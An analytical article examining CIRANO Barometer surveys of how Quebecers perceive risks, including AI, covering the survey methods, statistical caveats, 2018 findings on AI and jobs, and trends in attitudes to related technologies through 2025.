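# CIRANO Barometer surveys of how Quebecers perceive the risks of AI

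## Who runs the Barometer and how it measures perceived risk

The CIRANO Barometer is a recurring survey in which about 1,000 adults in Quebec rate how risky they find several dozen public issues, from flooding and crowded emergency rooms to cyberattacks. CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal, has run it eight times since 2011. The survey regularly covers some technologies, including nanotechnology, genetically modified food and internet-connected devices, but has covered AI far less regularly. CIRANO's published results on AI come mainly from the 2018 edition, in which 53% of Quebecers expected AI to cause many job losses, but only 17% thought they could lose their own job to it.

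### CIRANO, its partners and the two authors

CIRANO (Centre interuniversitaire de recherche en analyse des organisations) is a private non-profit organisation. According to *Baromètre CIRANO 2025* (De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2025), its funding comes from member organisations' dues, a Quebec government infrastructure grant, and grants and contracts won by its research teams. Its corporate partners include Hydro-Québec, the gas distributor Énergir, Bell Canada and several banks and insurers. Its public partners are Quebec's finance ministry, the province's ministry of economy, innovation and energy, a federal ministry and the City of Montreal. A dozen universities and schools are also partners.

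Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin started the survey in 2011, according to CIRANO's profile *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*. She has a doctorate in management science, with a focus on risk and insurance, and teaches at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, where she holds a full professorship in the mathematics and industrial engineering department. She was president and chief executive of CIRANO from 2016 to 2026, according to the profile *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin* from IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium. CIRANO (2026) announced in June that she would become IVADO's head on 1 September.

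CIRANO's page *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin* also lists her as scientific director of measurement tools, monitoring and surveys at Obvia, the Quebec-based observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology. Obvia runs its own surveys on AI. In the second half of 2025, for example, a committee of eleven union organisations and a scientific team questioned 4,595 unionised workers about AI in their jobs (Obvia, 2026).

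Her only co-author on the Barometer, Ingrid Peignier, is a project director at CIRANO and its senior director of partnerships and research transfer, so she also manages the centre's relations with its partners.

### The editions and the choice of issues

The Barometer's eight editions date from 2011, 2012, 2013, 2016, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2025. The list of issues grew from 47 in 2018, by CIRANO's count, to 54 in 2021, according to *Perception des risques au Québec* (De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2021). It then fell to 53 in 2022 and rose to 57 in 2025. CIRANO (2025) released the latest results on 19 December 2025.

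CIRANO tries to keep almost the whole list of issues from one edition to the next so that it can follow them over time. Before each edition, it reviews comparable surveys abroad, such as the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, the European Commission's Eurobarometer and the barometer of IRSN, the French institute for nuclear safety. It then consults its partners and collaborators, who help to spot emerging issues, check that the themes are relevant and improve the questionnaire. It has dropped some issues, such as nuclear power stations after Quebec closed its only one in December 2012. The 2025 edition kept all 53 issues from 2022 and added four: forest fires, food prices, access to public transport and homelessness.

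Several of the partners have a stake in the issues respondents rate. Énergir and Hydro-Québec sell energy, and respondents rate energy prices, wind farms and new gas and electricity plants. Bell Canada has an interest in how people see online data confidentiality, and the finance ministry in how they see the public debt. The report acknowledges the partners' comments on the questionnaire and states that its authors alone are responsible for its opinions, but it doesn't say which partner suggested what. This doesn't show that any partner skewed a question in its favour, but it does mean that the people who help decide what counts as an issue for Quebec are not neutral.

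CIRANO has run the survey at various points between April and October, and recent news can also affect the answers. In the summer of 2022, when petrol was near or above two dollars a litre, 82% of respondents saw energy prices as a great or very great risk, compared with 55% in August 2025, when petrol was about $1.60. The 2025 survey also took place during public hearings on SAAQclic, the troubled online platform of Quebec's automobile insurance board, at which several ministers testified. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier think the affair made people more sensitive to the government's competence with technology, so that year's trust ratings for digital issues may partly reflect this one well-publicized failure.

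### Who answered in 2025

The polling firm Léger conducted the 2025 survey from 25 to 28 August through its online panel of people who have agreed to answer web surveys. It drew names at random from the panel until it had filled quotas for region, age and sex. Léger contacted 1,624 people, and 1,004 completed the questionnaire in French or English. The acceptance rate of 61.8% is high, but it applies to people who had already volunteered for surveys, not to the population of Quebec.

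The Barometer then weighted the answers by age, sex, region, mother tongue, education and the presence of children, using the 2021 census. Weighting makes an under-represented group count for more, but it doesn't make the few members who answered more typical of their group.

Two groups are underrepresented in the raw sample. People aged 75 and over make up 6.3% of respondents but about 12% of Quebec's adults, while those aged 65 to 74 are overrepresented. People whose mother tongue is neither French nor English make up about 5% of the sample, or some 53 people, against 13.9% of the population, so each would need a weight of about 2.5 to correct the imbalance. People who can't comfortably read French or English, or who don't use the internet, are unlikely to have taken part. The absence of people who stay offline is the main problem for questions about digital technology, since they may well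 see connected devices or cyberattacks differently from people who fill in web surveys for a polling firm.

The household income question in the printed questionnaire still refers to 2020. If respondents took it literally, the 2025 comparisons between income groups use incomes from five years earlier.

### How precise the figures are

The authors' description of their sampling gives no margin of error. A rough yardstick is still useful. If Léger had drawn its 1,004 people at random from the whole adult population, the usual 95% margin on a percentage $p$ would be

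$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1004$, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The margin is larger when comparing two editions because both samples have error. For 1,004 people in 2025 and 1,000 in 2022, the margin on the difference is 4.4 points. A shift from 50% to 53% would be well within that margin, while the rise in opposition to immigration from 24% to 42% is about four times as large as the margin.

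Estimates for small groups are much less precise. The sample includes about 63 people aged 75 and over, and 41% of that age group named natural hazards among their main worries for Quebec. The margin of error for that figure is about 12 percentage points either way, before accounting for any loss of precision from weighting.

Strictly speaking, though, none of these margins applies, because the formula assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection, and in a panel of volunteers that chance is unknown. The formula covers random sampling error but not the bias that comes from who joins a panel, which a larger sample would not reduce. Comparisons over time are probably more reliable than the levels themselves, since a bias that stays the same in both years largely cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other. CIRANO's *Quelles sont les principales préoccupations des Québécois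 en 2022* (2022) describes another online survey with almost the same weighting variables, but the bias cancels out only if the panel itself has not changed much.

The Barometer's 90% threshold for statistical significance adds to the uncertainty. A difference passes if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in ten. Four of the 57 issues are new, which leaves 53 to compare with 2022. If opinion had not moved on any of them, about five ($53 \times 0.10 = 5.3$) would still appear to have changed. The trust ratings, with another 53 comparisons, would yield about five more.

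For example, the share of people who named transport infrastructure among their main personal worries rose from 4% to 6% (1.7 points before rounding), with a p-value of 0.095. The Barometer reports this as a significant increase, but it would not be significant at the more common 95% confidence level.

### The four ratings

Before the detailed ratings, respondents pick the one or two categories of risk that worry them most out of ten, first for themselves and then for Quebec. One category covers technological innovations, and the examples offered are genetically modified organisms, nanotechnology, genomics, connected devices, computer viruses and identity theft. AI is not among them. Then come four sets of ratings, in this order:

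| Rating | What respondents judge | Scale | Issues in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | The level of risk for Quebec | 1 negligible, 2 low, 3 medium, 4 great, 5 very great | 57 |
| Perceived benefit | The extent of the benefits for Quebec | 1 not at all beneficial to 5 very beneficial | 22 |
| Social acceptability | Their own position | 1 very favourable, 2 moderately favourable, 3 moderately opposed, 4 completely opposed | 22 |
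| Trust in government management | Their trust in how government manages the issue | 1 no trust at all to 5 complete trust | 57 |

The benefit and acceptability questions cover only 22 issues because asking about the benefits of a flood or of terrorism makes no sense. The questionnaire defines benefits broadly, as wealth, jobs, productivity, quality of life and economic development. It defines management as the government's capacity to protect the well-being, health, safety and interests of Quebec's population. "Government" includes both the federal and provincial levels, so a low score does not show which level people distrust.

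The risk rating has a similar limit, which the authors point out. When more people rate immigration as a great risk, the figure doesn't show whether they think Quebec admits too many immigrants or too few. The same would hold for a technology, which someone might rate as risky because it threatens privacy or because Quebec is slow to adopt it.

The acceptability question reminds respondents that they have just rated the risks and benefits, and asks where they stand "in the end". In the 2022 announcement, de Marcellis-Warin called Quebecers very consistent, because on every issue they opposed, perceived risk exceeded perceived benefit and trust was fairly low. The 2025 edition again describes its respondents as coherent. Some of that coherence may be real, but the question will tend to produce it by inviting people to add up their earlier answers. This objection applies less to the link with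 trust, because the trust question comes after the acceptability question. That link is also moderate, at least where a figure is reported. For homelessness, the correlation between perceived risk and trust is −0.327, so the two ratings share about 11% of their variation.

The four sets total 158 ratings, and the whole questionnaire took an average of 27 minutes and 20 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes in 2022. After the main ratings came questions on current topics, including two on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Respondents stated how familiar they were with it and how far they agreed with eleven statements, such as that it worried them personally or could make them lose their job. The published report has no section on their answers.

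### What happens to "don't know"

Each of the four questions lets respondents answer "don't know" or "no opinion". The Barometer excludes these answers from averages but includes them in percentages. This makes little difference for familiar issues such as the cost of living, which only 2% or 3% of respondents don't rate, but it matters a good deal for unfamiliar technologies.

Nanotechnology had the highest share of respondents unable to say how risky it is, at 32% in 2025. Its average of 2.84 out of 5 therefore describes only the other 68%. The reported 16% who see a great or very great risk in it are a share of all respondents, and among those who gave a rating the share is about 24% (16 divided by 68). A reader who sees only the 16% may interpret it as a lack of concern, when it partly reflects unfamiliarity with the technology.

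### The acceptability model

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier want to know why people oppose a project: because they find it risky, see no benefit in it, or don't trust the government to manage it. Their first method is a chart that places the 22 issues by their average ratings. The second is a logit model, a standard regression for outcomes with two values, here 1 for favourable and 0 for opposed. In its simplest form it reads

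$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_R R + \beta_B B + \beta_T T$$

where $p$ is the probability that a person is favourable, and $R$, $B$ and $T$ are that person's ratings of risk, benefit and trust. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Each coefficient $\beta$ gives the effect of one rating with the others held constant, and $e^{\beta}$, the odds ratio, is the number by which the odds are multiplied when that rating goes up by one step. One would expect $\beta_R$ to be negative and the other two positive.

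The model they estimated for mining in 2025 differs from this in two ways. First, it predicts whether people agree that Quebec should rely more on its mineral resources to support its economy, as 72% did, rather than whether they favour or oppose mining. Second, its predictors include age, sex, income, region, sources of information, general worries and the acceptability rating itself, as well as risk, benefit and trust. The model treats the ratings as categories, so each odds ratio compares one group with a reference group.

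Perceived benefit had the largest effect. People who saw mining as rather or very beneficial had 3.6 times the odds of agreeing, compared with people who saw little or no benefit. People who trusted the government to manage mining had 2.1 times the odds of those who did not. People who saw the risk as "great" or "very great" had 0.6 times the odds of those who saw little risk, a borderline result at the 95% threshold. CIRANO (2025) describes support as driven mainly by economic benefits and, to a lesser extent, by trust.

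An odds ratio of 3.6 means that the odds of agreeing, not the probability, are 3.6 times as high. Someone with an even chance of agreeing (odds of 1 to 1) would move to odds of 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%.

The ranking of benefits above trust is also less certain than the summary suggests, because the 95% intervals overlap widely (2.1 to 6.4 for benefits, 1.3 to 3.5 for trust). Including acceptability among the predictors makes the comparison harder to interpret. People who favour mining tend to want more of it (their odds were 2.6 times higher), and if they favour it because they see benefits, the model attributes part of the effect of benefits to acceptability. Since everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, the model cannot show whether seeing benefits leads people to support mining or whether supporters look for benefits.

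The treatment of undecided people calls for the most caution. On the mining question, 13% said no and 15% said they did not know, and the study coded both groups as 0. More than half of the people coded as "not in agreement" had therefore expressed no disagreement. In the model, respondents with no opinion on the government's management of mining also had about half the odds of agreeing as those who distrusted it. The paper interprets this as a sign that a lack of information or opinion holds back support. It could equally mean that people who answer "don't know" to one question about mining tend to do the same on the next.

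## The 2018 questions on AI, jobs and government action

In the 2018 Barometer, 1,013 Quebec adults answered online questions about AI from 5 to 10 April. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their answers are a historical baseline for what people expected of AI before generative AI reached the public.

*Baromètre CIRANO 2018* (De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018) treats AI as a case study, separate from the 47 issues that respondents rated that year. AI therefore has no 2018 score for perceived risk or for trust in government management to compare with those for cyberattacks or nanotechnology. The AI questions cover jobs, general attitudes and policy.

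### The definition respondents saw

10% of respondents said they did not know at all what "artificial intelligence" was. Another 44% thought they knew, 33% said they knew and 13% said they knew precisely. Respondents estimated their own knowledge, and nobody tested it.

The questionnaire defined AI for respondents as a computer program or robot "capable of reflecting and thinking for itself beyond its initial programming" (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018, *Baromètre CIRANO 2018 Étude de cas sur l'intelligence artificielle*). Its examples were self-driving vehicles, robots that help doctors make decisions, and home devices such as smart watches and phone-controlled heating.

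The two halves of this definition conflict, because heating that someone turns up by phone only follows an instruction and does no thinking beyond its programming. A respondent who focused on the first half may have pictured a robot from a film and answered with some alarm, while one who focused on the heating example may have seen AI as a minor convenience. The thirteen statements that respondents then judged were also about "the development of artificial intelligence and robots", which includes factory robots with no AI, so some of the fear of job losses is probably fear of automation in general.

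The examples in the definition of AI seem to have influenced answers to one question. Asked which sectors would benefit most from AI, 62% of respondents chose home automation, slightly more than manufacturing (60%) and medicine (56%). Only 23% chose customer service, where the example on the list was a chatbot. Home automation probably would not have come first if the definition had not mentioned it. But the definition also mentioned self-driving vehicles, and only 39% chose transport, so the examples can't explain everything. Measuring their effect would have required showing different definitions to randomly chosen halves of the sample, and CIRANO reports no such test.

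### "More curious than worried"

Respondents rated each of the thirteen statements on a five-point scale of agreement. In the table, "agree" combines the top two points and "disagree" combines the bottom two.

| The development of AI and robots... | Agree | Moderately agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risks dehumanising some services | 65% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| will directly change many workers' tasks | 61% | 28% | 9% | 3% |
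| risks making many workers lose their jobs | 53% | 29% | 15% | 3% |
| interests you | 45% | 34% | 19% | 2% |
| will make businesses perform better | 42% | 34% | 17% | 7% |
| worries you for Quebec as a whole | 35% | 28% | 31% | 6% |
| worries you personally | 35% | 28% | 35% | 3% |
| will improve your daily life | 29% | 35% | 28% | 8% |
| will directly change your tasks at work | 26% | 23% | 41% | 10% |
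| is a positive development for society | 25% | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| will create jobs | 23% | 31% | 41% | 5% |
| is a solution to the current labour shortage | 21% | 34% | 38% | 7% |
| risks making you lose your job | 17% | 18% | 54% | 12% |

De Marcellis-Warin concluded that Quebecers were "more curious than worried" about AI, according to CIRANO's English press release, *Quebecers are less worried about their own job*. This conclusion is presumably based on the 45% who said AI interested them and the 35% who said it worried them, though the release gives neither figure. The gap of about ten points is too large to be sampling error alone, so the conclusion holds as a comparison of those two statements.

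This summary of public opinion is too cheerful. People can be both interested in AI and worried about it, and someone who expects to lose work to a machine has good reason to be interested in it. CIRANO has not published how many people agreed with both statements. Responses leaned negative on the statements that required a judgement about AI's effects. 65% of respondents thought AI risked dehumanising some services, while 25% called it a positive development for society and 29% disagreed. Nearly twice as many people rejected the idea that AI would create jobs as accepted it. The one clear benefit that many respondents expected was better business performance, and they may not have expected to share in it.

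The French press release, CIRANO's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), also treats the middle answer inconsistently. It states that a majority believed AI would make businesses perform better, since only 17% disagreed. That is true only if the 34% who "moderately" agreed are included. If moderate answers are included throughout, 63% were personally worried about AI and 34% thought they could lose their job because of it. But for the job figures, the release counts only the top two points of the scale.

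### Other people's jobs and one's own

In its headline, CIRANO contrasted respondents' views of the labour market with their views of their own situation. The figures were 53% against 17% for lost jobs, and 61% against 26% for changed tasks. In the launch slides, *Dévoilement des résultats du Baromètre CIRANO 2018*, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier conclude that Quebecers do not fear for their own jobs. De Marcellis-Warin also told the Quebec news site Pieuvre.ca that people worried little about the effect on their own jobs (*L'intelligence artificielle version québécoise*, 2018).

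Both summaries somewhat overstate the answers. The statement was that AI *risks* causing job losses, which a person can accept without expecting any. Only a modest majority, 54%, rejected the idea that their own job was at risk. The rest agreed, agreed moderately or didn't know.

The two answers don't contradict each other, since the survey didn't define "many". If everyone believed that one worker in six would lose a job to AI, and knew who those workers were, all respondents could agree with the general statement while only a sixth of workers agreed with the personal one. Optimism bias, the tendency to expect bad things to happen mainly to others, may well also explain part of the gap.

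At least one serious forecast of the time also supported respondents who thought their own job was safe, so the 17% figure doesn't look complacent. *Intelligence artificielle et impacts sur l'emploi* (De Marcellis-Warin, 2023) lists two forecasts for Canada. The OECD estimated in 2016 that 9.2% of jobs could be fully automated and that another 23.5% could change greatly. The Brookfield Institute in Toronto put 42% of workers at high risk over the next ten to twenty years.

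Three features of the survey would also have widened the gap:

- The percentages cover all adults, including retired people and others with no job to lose. The share among people in work was probably higher than 17%, though below the 27% found among skilled and manual workers, whom CIRANO singles out as more fearful than average.
- The statements set no date. A worker five years from retirement could expect great upheaval and still feel safe.
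- Jobs were plentiful. Quebec's unemployment rate was 5.4% in April 2018, and the share of Quebecers who saw unemployment as a great or very great risk had fallen from 46% in 2016 to 26%.

About 35% of respondents were worried for themselves and 35% for Quebec, so worry did not show the gap seen in the job forecasts. Only 17% thought their own job was at risk, so at least half of those who were worried for themselves must have had another reason. The questionnaire had no question about what it was. It may have been dehumanised services, which 65% feared, or the safety of their data, given the demand for data protection.

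### Who feared for their job

Fear of losing one's own job was less common among university graduates (11%) than among people whose highest diploma was from college (19%), the level between secondary school and university in Quebec, or from secondary school (20%). It was more common in households earning less than $80,000 a year and in greater Montreal (21%). General worry about AI was also significantly higher among people with a secondary diploma and those in households earning under $40,000.

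Among English speakers, 22% feared for their own job, compared with 15% of French speakers. This difference is weaker evidence. If English speakers made up about 8% of the sample, close to their share of Quebec's population, the 22% describes some 80 people, and chance could easily produce a seven-point gap. Many English speakers also live in greater Montreal, where fear was higher, and CIRANO compares the groups one characteristic at a time, so its results can't separate the effect of language from that of location. Education, income and occupation also overlap heavily, so the results show that less educated, poorer and manual workers felt more exposed, but not which of these characteristics mattered most.

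Expectations of AI's benefits also varied between groups. Men were much more likely than women to think that AI would improve business performance (51% against 34%), as were people in greater Quebec City compared with those in greater Montreal (53% against 39%). Agreement was 45% among French speakers, 33% among English speakers and 28% among people with another mother tongue.

Fear for one's job was partly separate from a wider unease about technology. In the Barometer's opening question about personal worries, only 9% of skilled and manual workers chose technological innovations, compared with 31% of people working in science and technology. Manual workers seem to have worried about technology mostly when it threatened their work, and technical workers about risks their training helped them see, such as computer viruses.

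### What people wanted from government

The questionnaire then asked what governments should do first about the arrival of AI and robots. It offered eight answers:

| Priority for government | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Help employees who may be laid off because of new digital technologies | 54% |
| Protect personal data collected by connected devices and AI programs | 47% |
| Provide ethical oversight of AI development | 42% |
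| Fund businesses to train their employees in digital technologies | 34% |
| Inform people better about new digital technologies and their advantages | 34% |
| Invest in research to support innovation using AI | 25% |
| Set up digital education programmes | 16% |
| Not intervene at all | 6% |

The three most popular answers on government action all dealt with possible harm. Only a quarter of respondents chose investment in AI research, and hardly anyone wanted government not to intervene. These priorities are hard to reconcile with a public that was more curious than worried. According to Peignier, support for helping laid-off workers did not vary with income, region, occupation, education or language. Fear for one's own job did vary with most of these, so people were not just asking for help for themselves.

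The press release reports the figures for laid-off workers, personal data and training but omits ethical oversight, which came third, eight points ahead of training. It also describes the 47% as people who consider data protection "essential", although respondents were asked only for their priorities. The shares add up to 258%, so respondents chose between two and three answers on average, and someone who left an answer out may still have supported it.

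Most respondents were also willing to take training to adapt to technological change. The share was 60% in the slides, with 16% unsure, and 61% in the press release and the full report. De Marcellis-Warin took this as a sign that Quebecers wanted to be part of the solution, though people may also retrain because they fear what will happen if they don't.

Willingness to take training was lowest in several of the groups that felt most exposed. It was 55% among skilled and manual workers and 54% in households earning under $40,000, compared with 71% in households earning over $80,000 and 71% among people with a postgraduate degree. Men were more willing than women (67% against 54%). The figures don't show why. Manual workers may doubt that a course would lead to a job, or may be unable to take time off for one, and the question mentioned neither cost nor length. Whatever the reason, voluntary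 training would tend to reach the people least at risk.

### Self-driving vehicles

The same questionnaire included a case study on transport, which provides the Barometer's only 2018 results on a specific use of AI that people might encounter on the street. In *Baromètre CIRANO 2018 Étude de cas sur la mobilité durable*, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2018) report that 37% of Quebecers favoured having more self-driving vehicles, while 86% favoured having more electric ones. Support for self-driving vehicles fell with age, from 49% among people under 35 to 12% among those aged 75 and over, and was higher among men (42%) than women (33%).

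In March 2018, less than three weeks before the survey began, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla using its Autopilot system was involved in a fatal crash in California. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier suggest that the accidents may have put people off, but still consider 37% fairly high in the circumstances. Without a figure from before March, nobody can say how much the accidents reduced support.

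People who did not favour more self-driving vehicles were less familiar with the term AI and more worried about it. Their average personal worry was 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.74 among supporters. Only 40% of them were ready to hand over some of their own tasks to an AI or a robot, compared with 70% of supporters. These figures imply that about half of all respondents were ready to do so. The link with worry comes partly from the survey's definition of AI, which gave the self-driving vehicle as its first example, so people who disliked such vehicles could report worry about "AI" for that reason alone. The full report calls this group "against" self-driving vehicles, but the slides call it "not for" them, which could include the undecided.

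### Risks the questions left out

The 2018 AI questions were mainly about work. None of the thirteen statements mentioned the use of AI for fraud, cyberattacks, propaganda or military purposes. They also left out discrimination by automated decisions and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems. The last omission is odd, because the survey's definition of AI described machines that think beyond their programming. Privacy and ethics appeared only among the priorities for government, so the answers show that people wanted action on them but not how great they thought the danger was.

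The 35% who were worried may have been thinking of any of these risks or none of them, and the survey can't show that Quebecers were unconcerned about a risk it didn't cover. Some of these risks have since become prominent, with fraud and false news topping the list of fears about AI in a later survey by Université Laval's digital transformation academy, ATN (2026).

### Obvia's survey of unionised workers

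In 2025, after generative AI had arrived in workplaces, Obvia surveyed 4,595 unionised workers about AI and jobs. Its report *L'IA et le travail au Québec*, published in May 2026, summarises the results. The sample was not random. Women made up 68% of it, and the best-represented sectors were public services, health and education.

Nearly 60% of these workers used AI at work at least occasionally, mostly generative AI and mostly for peripheral tasks. Among regular users, 44% reported productivity gains and 26% a loss of efficiency. AI lightened the workload for 42% and made it heavier for 17%, while stress fell for 28% and rose for 27%. The roughly 20% who had no choice about using it reported heavier workloads and more stress. Another 22% said that algorithms supervised or coordinated their work, a use the 2018 questions did not cover. Only 12% agreed that their employer had consulted staff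 before introducing AI.

In Obvia's survey, 18% feared that AI would replace them. This is almost the same as the 2018 figure of 17%, seven years earlier, but the two don't form a trend. The 2018 figure covers all adults, including those without a job, and comes from a panel sample that CIRANO weighted to match the population. Obvia's covers only union members, who often have more job security than other workers, and its sample has a large share of public employees. The questions also differed. In 2018, respondents were judging "AI and robots", with smart heating among the examples. Leaving out people without jobs would tend to raise the later figure and job security would tend to lower it, so even the direction of any real change is unknown.

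The unions also had an interest in the results, and they took part in the study through the committee that ran it. After publication, ten unions called for stricter oversight of AI at work, according to *OBVIA report on AI in the workplace* (2026), a statement from APTS, a union of health and social services staff. That interest is no reason to dismiss the figures, and 18% is not an alarming figure for a union to publish.

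Comparing which groups most feared replacement in each survey is safer than comparing overall levels of fear. In 2025, as in 2018, fear was highest among industrial or manual workers and people with less education. In 2018 that matched the common picture of automation as a robot on a production line. By 2026, however, Obvia notes that most forecasts put office work and skilled occupations at greatest risk.

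## What the Barometer tracked from 2018 to 2025 without AI on its list

AI is not among the 57 issues that Quebecers rated in the 2025 Barometer, although half of Quebec's internet users had tried it by the end of that year. The list does include cryptocurrencies, nanotechnology and smart watches. None of the six examples in the broader category of technological innovations is AI. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier point out that CIRANO has used the same ten categories since 2011.

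In 2025, 9% of respondents put technological innovations among their main personal worries. Only 6% put them among their main worries for Quebec, the lowest share of any category. Neither figure had changed significantly since the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. These figures may miss some worry about AI, because no category obviously covered it. A person who feared losing a job to AI might well have chosen economic risks, which included unemployment as an example. Respondents could also pick no more than two categories, so some who worried about technology may have chosen the cost of living or crowded emergency rooms instead.

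### The 2021 and 2022 editions

AI was also missing from the earlier lists. The 2025 list contains all 53 issues from 2022 plus four new ones, so AI was not on the 2022 list. CIRANO's annexes also give 2021 results for those 53 issues, which were all but one of the 54 it covered that year.

The edition by de Marcellis-Warin, Peignier and Gleize (2022) has detailed chapters on the health system, public health and the economy, but its table of contents lists nothing on AI. This is only weak evidence that CIRANO asked nothing about AI, because the 2025 questionnaire has two questions on generative AI that don't appear in that year's table of contents either. The 2022 report doesn't list its questionnaire among its annexes, so a question that CIRANO asked but didn't analyse would be hard to spot.

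The two questions from 2025 are in a block on education and the workforce. The first offers the same four levels of familiarity as in 2018. The second repeats eleven of the thirteen statements from 2018, including the four on jobs and tasks that CIRANO used for its headline that year. It omits the statements that AI "interests you" and that it is a positive development for society. Without the statement about interest, CIRANO can't repeat the comparison that apparently led it to call Quebecers more curious than worried.

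The questions also changed subject, from AI and robots in 2018 to generative AI alone in 2025. The new subject is much clearer, but the change makes it hard to identify a trend. If CIRANO publishes the answers and they show that worry has risen, the cause could be a shift in opinion or the new subject.

### AI as a source of disinformation

AI does appear in the 2025 report as background to the survey. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier cite the office of Quebec's chief scientist, which links today's "information disorders" to changes in the media, geopolitical tensions and the rapid rise of AI. They also cite the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec on how generative AI makes it easier to produce fake images, deepfakes and cloned voices. They argue that these tools, combined with social media algorithms, make it harder to tell true from false.

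The survey asked more narrowly how confident respondents were in their ability to identify disinformation. Some 7% were completely confident and 36% fairly confident, which gives the 43% that the report highlights. Another 44% were moderately confident, and 13% had little or no confidence.

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier treat the 43% as a threat to public debate and democratic health, and write in their summary that fewer than half of Quebecers feel able to identify disinformation. This counts people who felt moderately confident as feeling unable. They could just as accurately have written that only 13% lacked confidence.

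A bigger problem is that the question measured confidence rather than skill. Someone who shares a deepfake believing it to be real may be very sure of their judgement, so a rise in the 43% would not necessarily be good news. Measuring skill would require showing people real and fake items and counting their mistakes. The question also didn't mention AI, and the report gives no figure from an earlier edition, so the result can't show whether generative AI has made people less confident.

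Among respondents, 32% relied heavily on social networks for information, but only 12% trusted them and 54% distrusted them. Far more respondents (62%) trusted independent experts, but only 20% relied heavily on them. Many Quebecers therefore seem to know that social networks are unreliable, and a good number use them anyway.

### Five related issues in 2025

Five of the 57 issues are close to AI in some way. The averages are out of 5 and exclude "don't know" answers.

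| Issue | Great or very great risk | Average risk | Average trust in government | Average benefit | Favourable | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 26% | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.20 | 65% | 25% |
| Nanotechnology | 16% | 2.84 | 2.84 | 3.19 | 42% | 23% |
| Genomics in health | 20% | 2.94 | 2.84 | 3.04 | 42% | 29% |
| Cyberattacks | 55% | 3.71 | 2.39 | not asked | not asked | not asked |
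| Online data confidentiality | 56% | 3.73 | 2.45 | not asked | not asked | not asked |

The questions on connected devices and data confidentiality overlap. One is about "the use" of connected devices, such as smart watches, and the other is about the confidentiality of data on the internet "or via connected devices". Respondents could have the same watch in mind for both, yet more than twice as many saw a great risk in the second. Connected devices are also one of only five issues on which average trust in government management exceeded 3. On this issue, 25% of respondents distrusted the government, compared with 48% on data confidentiality.

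Perhaps people like the devices but fear what happens to their data. The wording probably matters too, since one question names a product and the other a possible harm. If CIRANO added AI to its list, it would also have to choose between naming the technology and naming a harm. "The use of AI" might score close to connected devices and "fraud using AI" close to cyberattacks, and neither figure alone would measure the overall perceived risk of AI.

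The report's summary of these technologies is too favourable. According to the summary, benefits far exceed risks for technological and health issues, including connected devices and nanotechnology. For both, the gap between average benefit and average risk is about a third of a point, compared with 1.2 points for vaccination and only 0.1 for genomics. Thirty-four percent of respondents couldn't rate the benefits of nanotechnology.

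De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier also warn that an unexpected event could turn opinion against a few technological innovations, because people see them as moderately risky and have low trust in the government to manage them. The warning is sensible, but "low trust" is slightly misleading for nanotechnology. Only 23% of respondents distrusted the government to manage it, one of the lowest shares for any issue, and 34% had no opinion. Opinion could shift quickly after an accident, mainly because so many people haven't formed a view yet.

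The suspected effect of the SAAQclic affair on trust doesn't show in the results for cyberattacks and data confidentiality, the two issues with the lowest trust in the table and the ones where one might most expect it. Between 2022 and 2025, distrust rose from 48% to 50% on cyberattacks and from 47% to 48% on data confidentiality. Both changes are well within sampling error.

### Why support for nanotechnology fell

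For four of the five issues, the share of Quebecers who saw a great or very great risk was fairly stable, differing by no more than three points between 2018 and 2025. For cyberattacks, it jumped from 48% in 2018 to 60% in 2021, then eased to 57% in 2022 and 55% in 2025. The jump came before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI can't explain it.

Social acceptability moved more. Support for nanotechnology fell by ten points in seven years, which looks like a public turning against a technology. The other answers suggest something different:

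| | Year | Favourable | Opposed | Don't know | Favourable among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2018 | 52% | 22% | 26% | 70% |
| | 2025 | 42% | 23% | 35% | 65% |
| Genomics in health | 2018 | 49% | 31% | 20% | 61% |
| | 2025 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Connected devices | 2018 | 65% | 27% | 8% | 71% |
| | 2025 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |

The last column leaves out people who didn't know. For nanotechnology, the calculation is

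$$\frac{52}{52+22} = 70\% \text{ in 2018}, \qquad \frac{42}{42+23} = 65\% \text{ in 2025}$$

Opposition to nanotechnology barely changed, while the share answering "don't know" rose by nine points, almost as much as support fell. Among people with an opinion, support fell by five or six points, only slightly more than chance could produce in groups of this size. The Barometer questions different people each time, so these are net changes, and some supporters may have become opponents while some opponents became unsure. But the simplest reading is that support fell more because people became unsure than because they turned against nanotechnology.

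This is even clearer for genomics. Support fell by seven points, but opposition also fell slightly, and the balance among people with an opinion hardly changed. For connected devices, which most people have seen or own, few respondents were unsure in either year. Support ended where it began, but it rose to 70% in 2021, during the pandemic, so a comparison starting that year would show a decline.

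Part of the growing uncertainty about nanotechnology and genomics may not be specific to those topics. CIRANO asked the acceptability question about 17 issues in both 2018 and 2025, and "don't know" answers rose on all of them, including vaccination (from 2% to 4%) and immigration (from 2% to 5%). The average rise was about four points. Something general must have changed, perhaps the length of the questionnaire or the make-up of the online panel. A rise of nine points is still well above the average, so nanotechnology and genomics probably became less clear to people, but by less than the raw figures imply.

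Views of nanotechnology may also have become less favourable. The share of respondents who considered its risk low or negligible fell from 32% to 24%, while the share who saw a great or very great risk rose from 13% to 16%. Uncertainty explains most of the drop in low-risk ratings, but perhaps not all of it.

### Why these ratings can't stand in for opinion on AI

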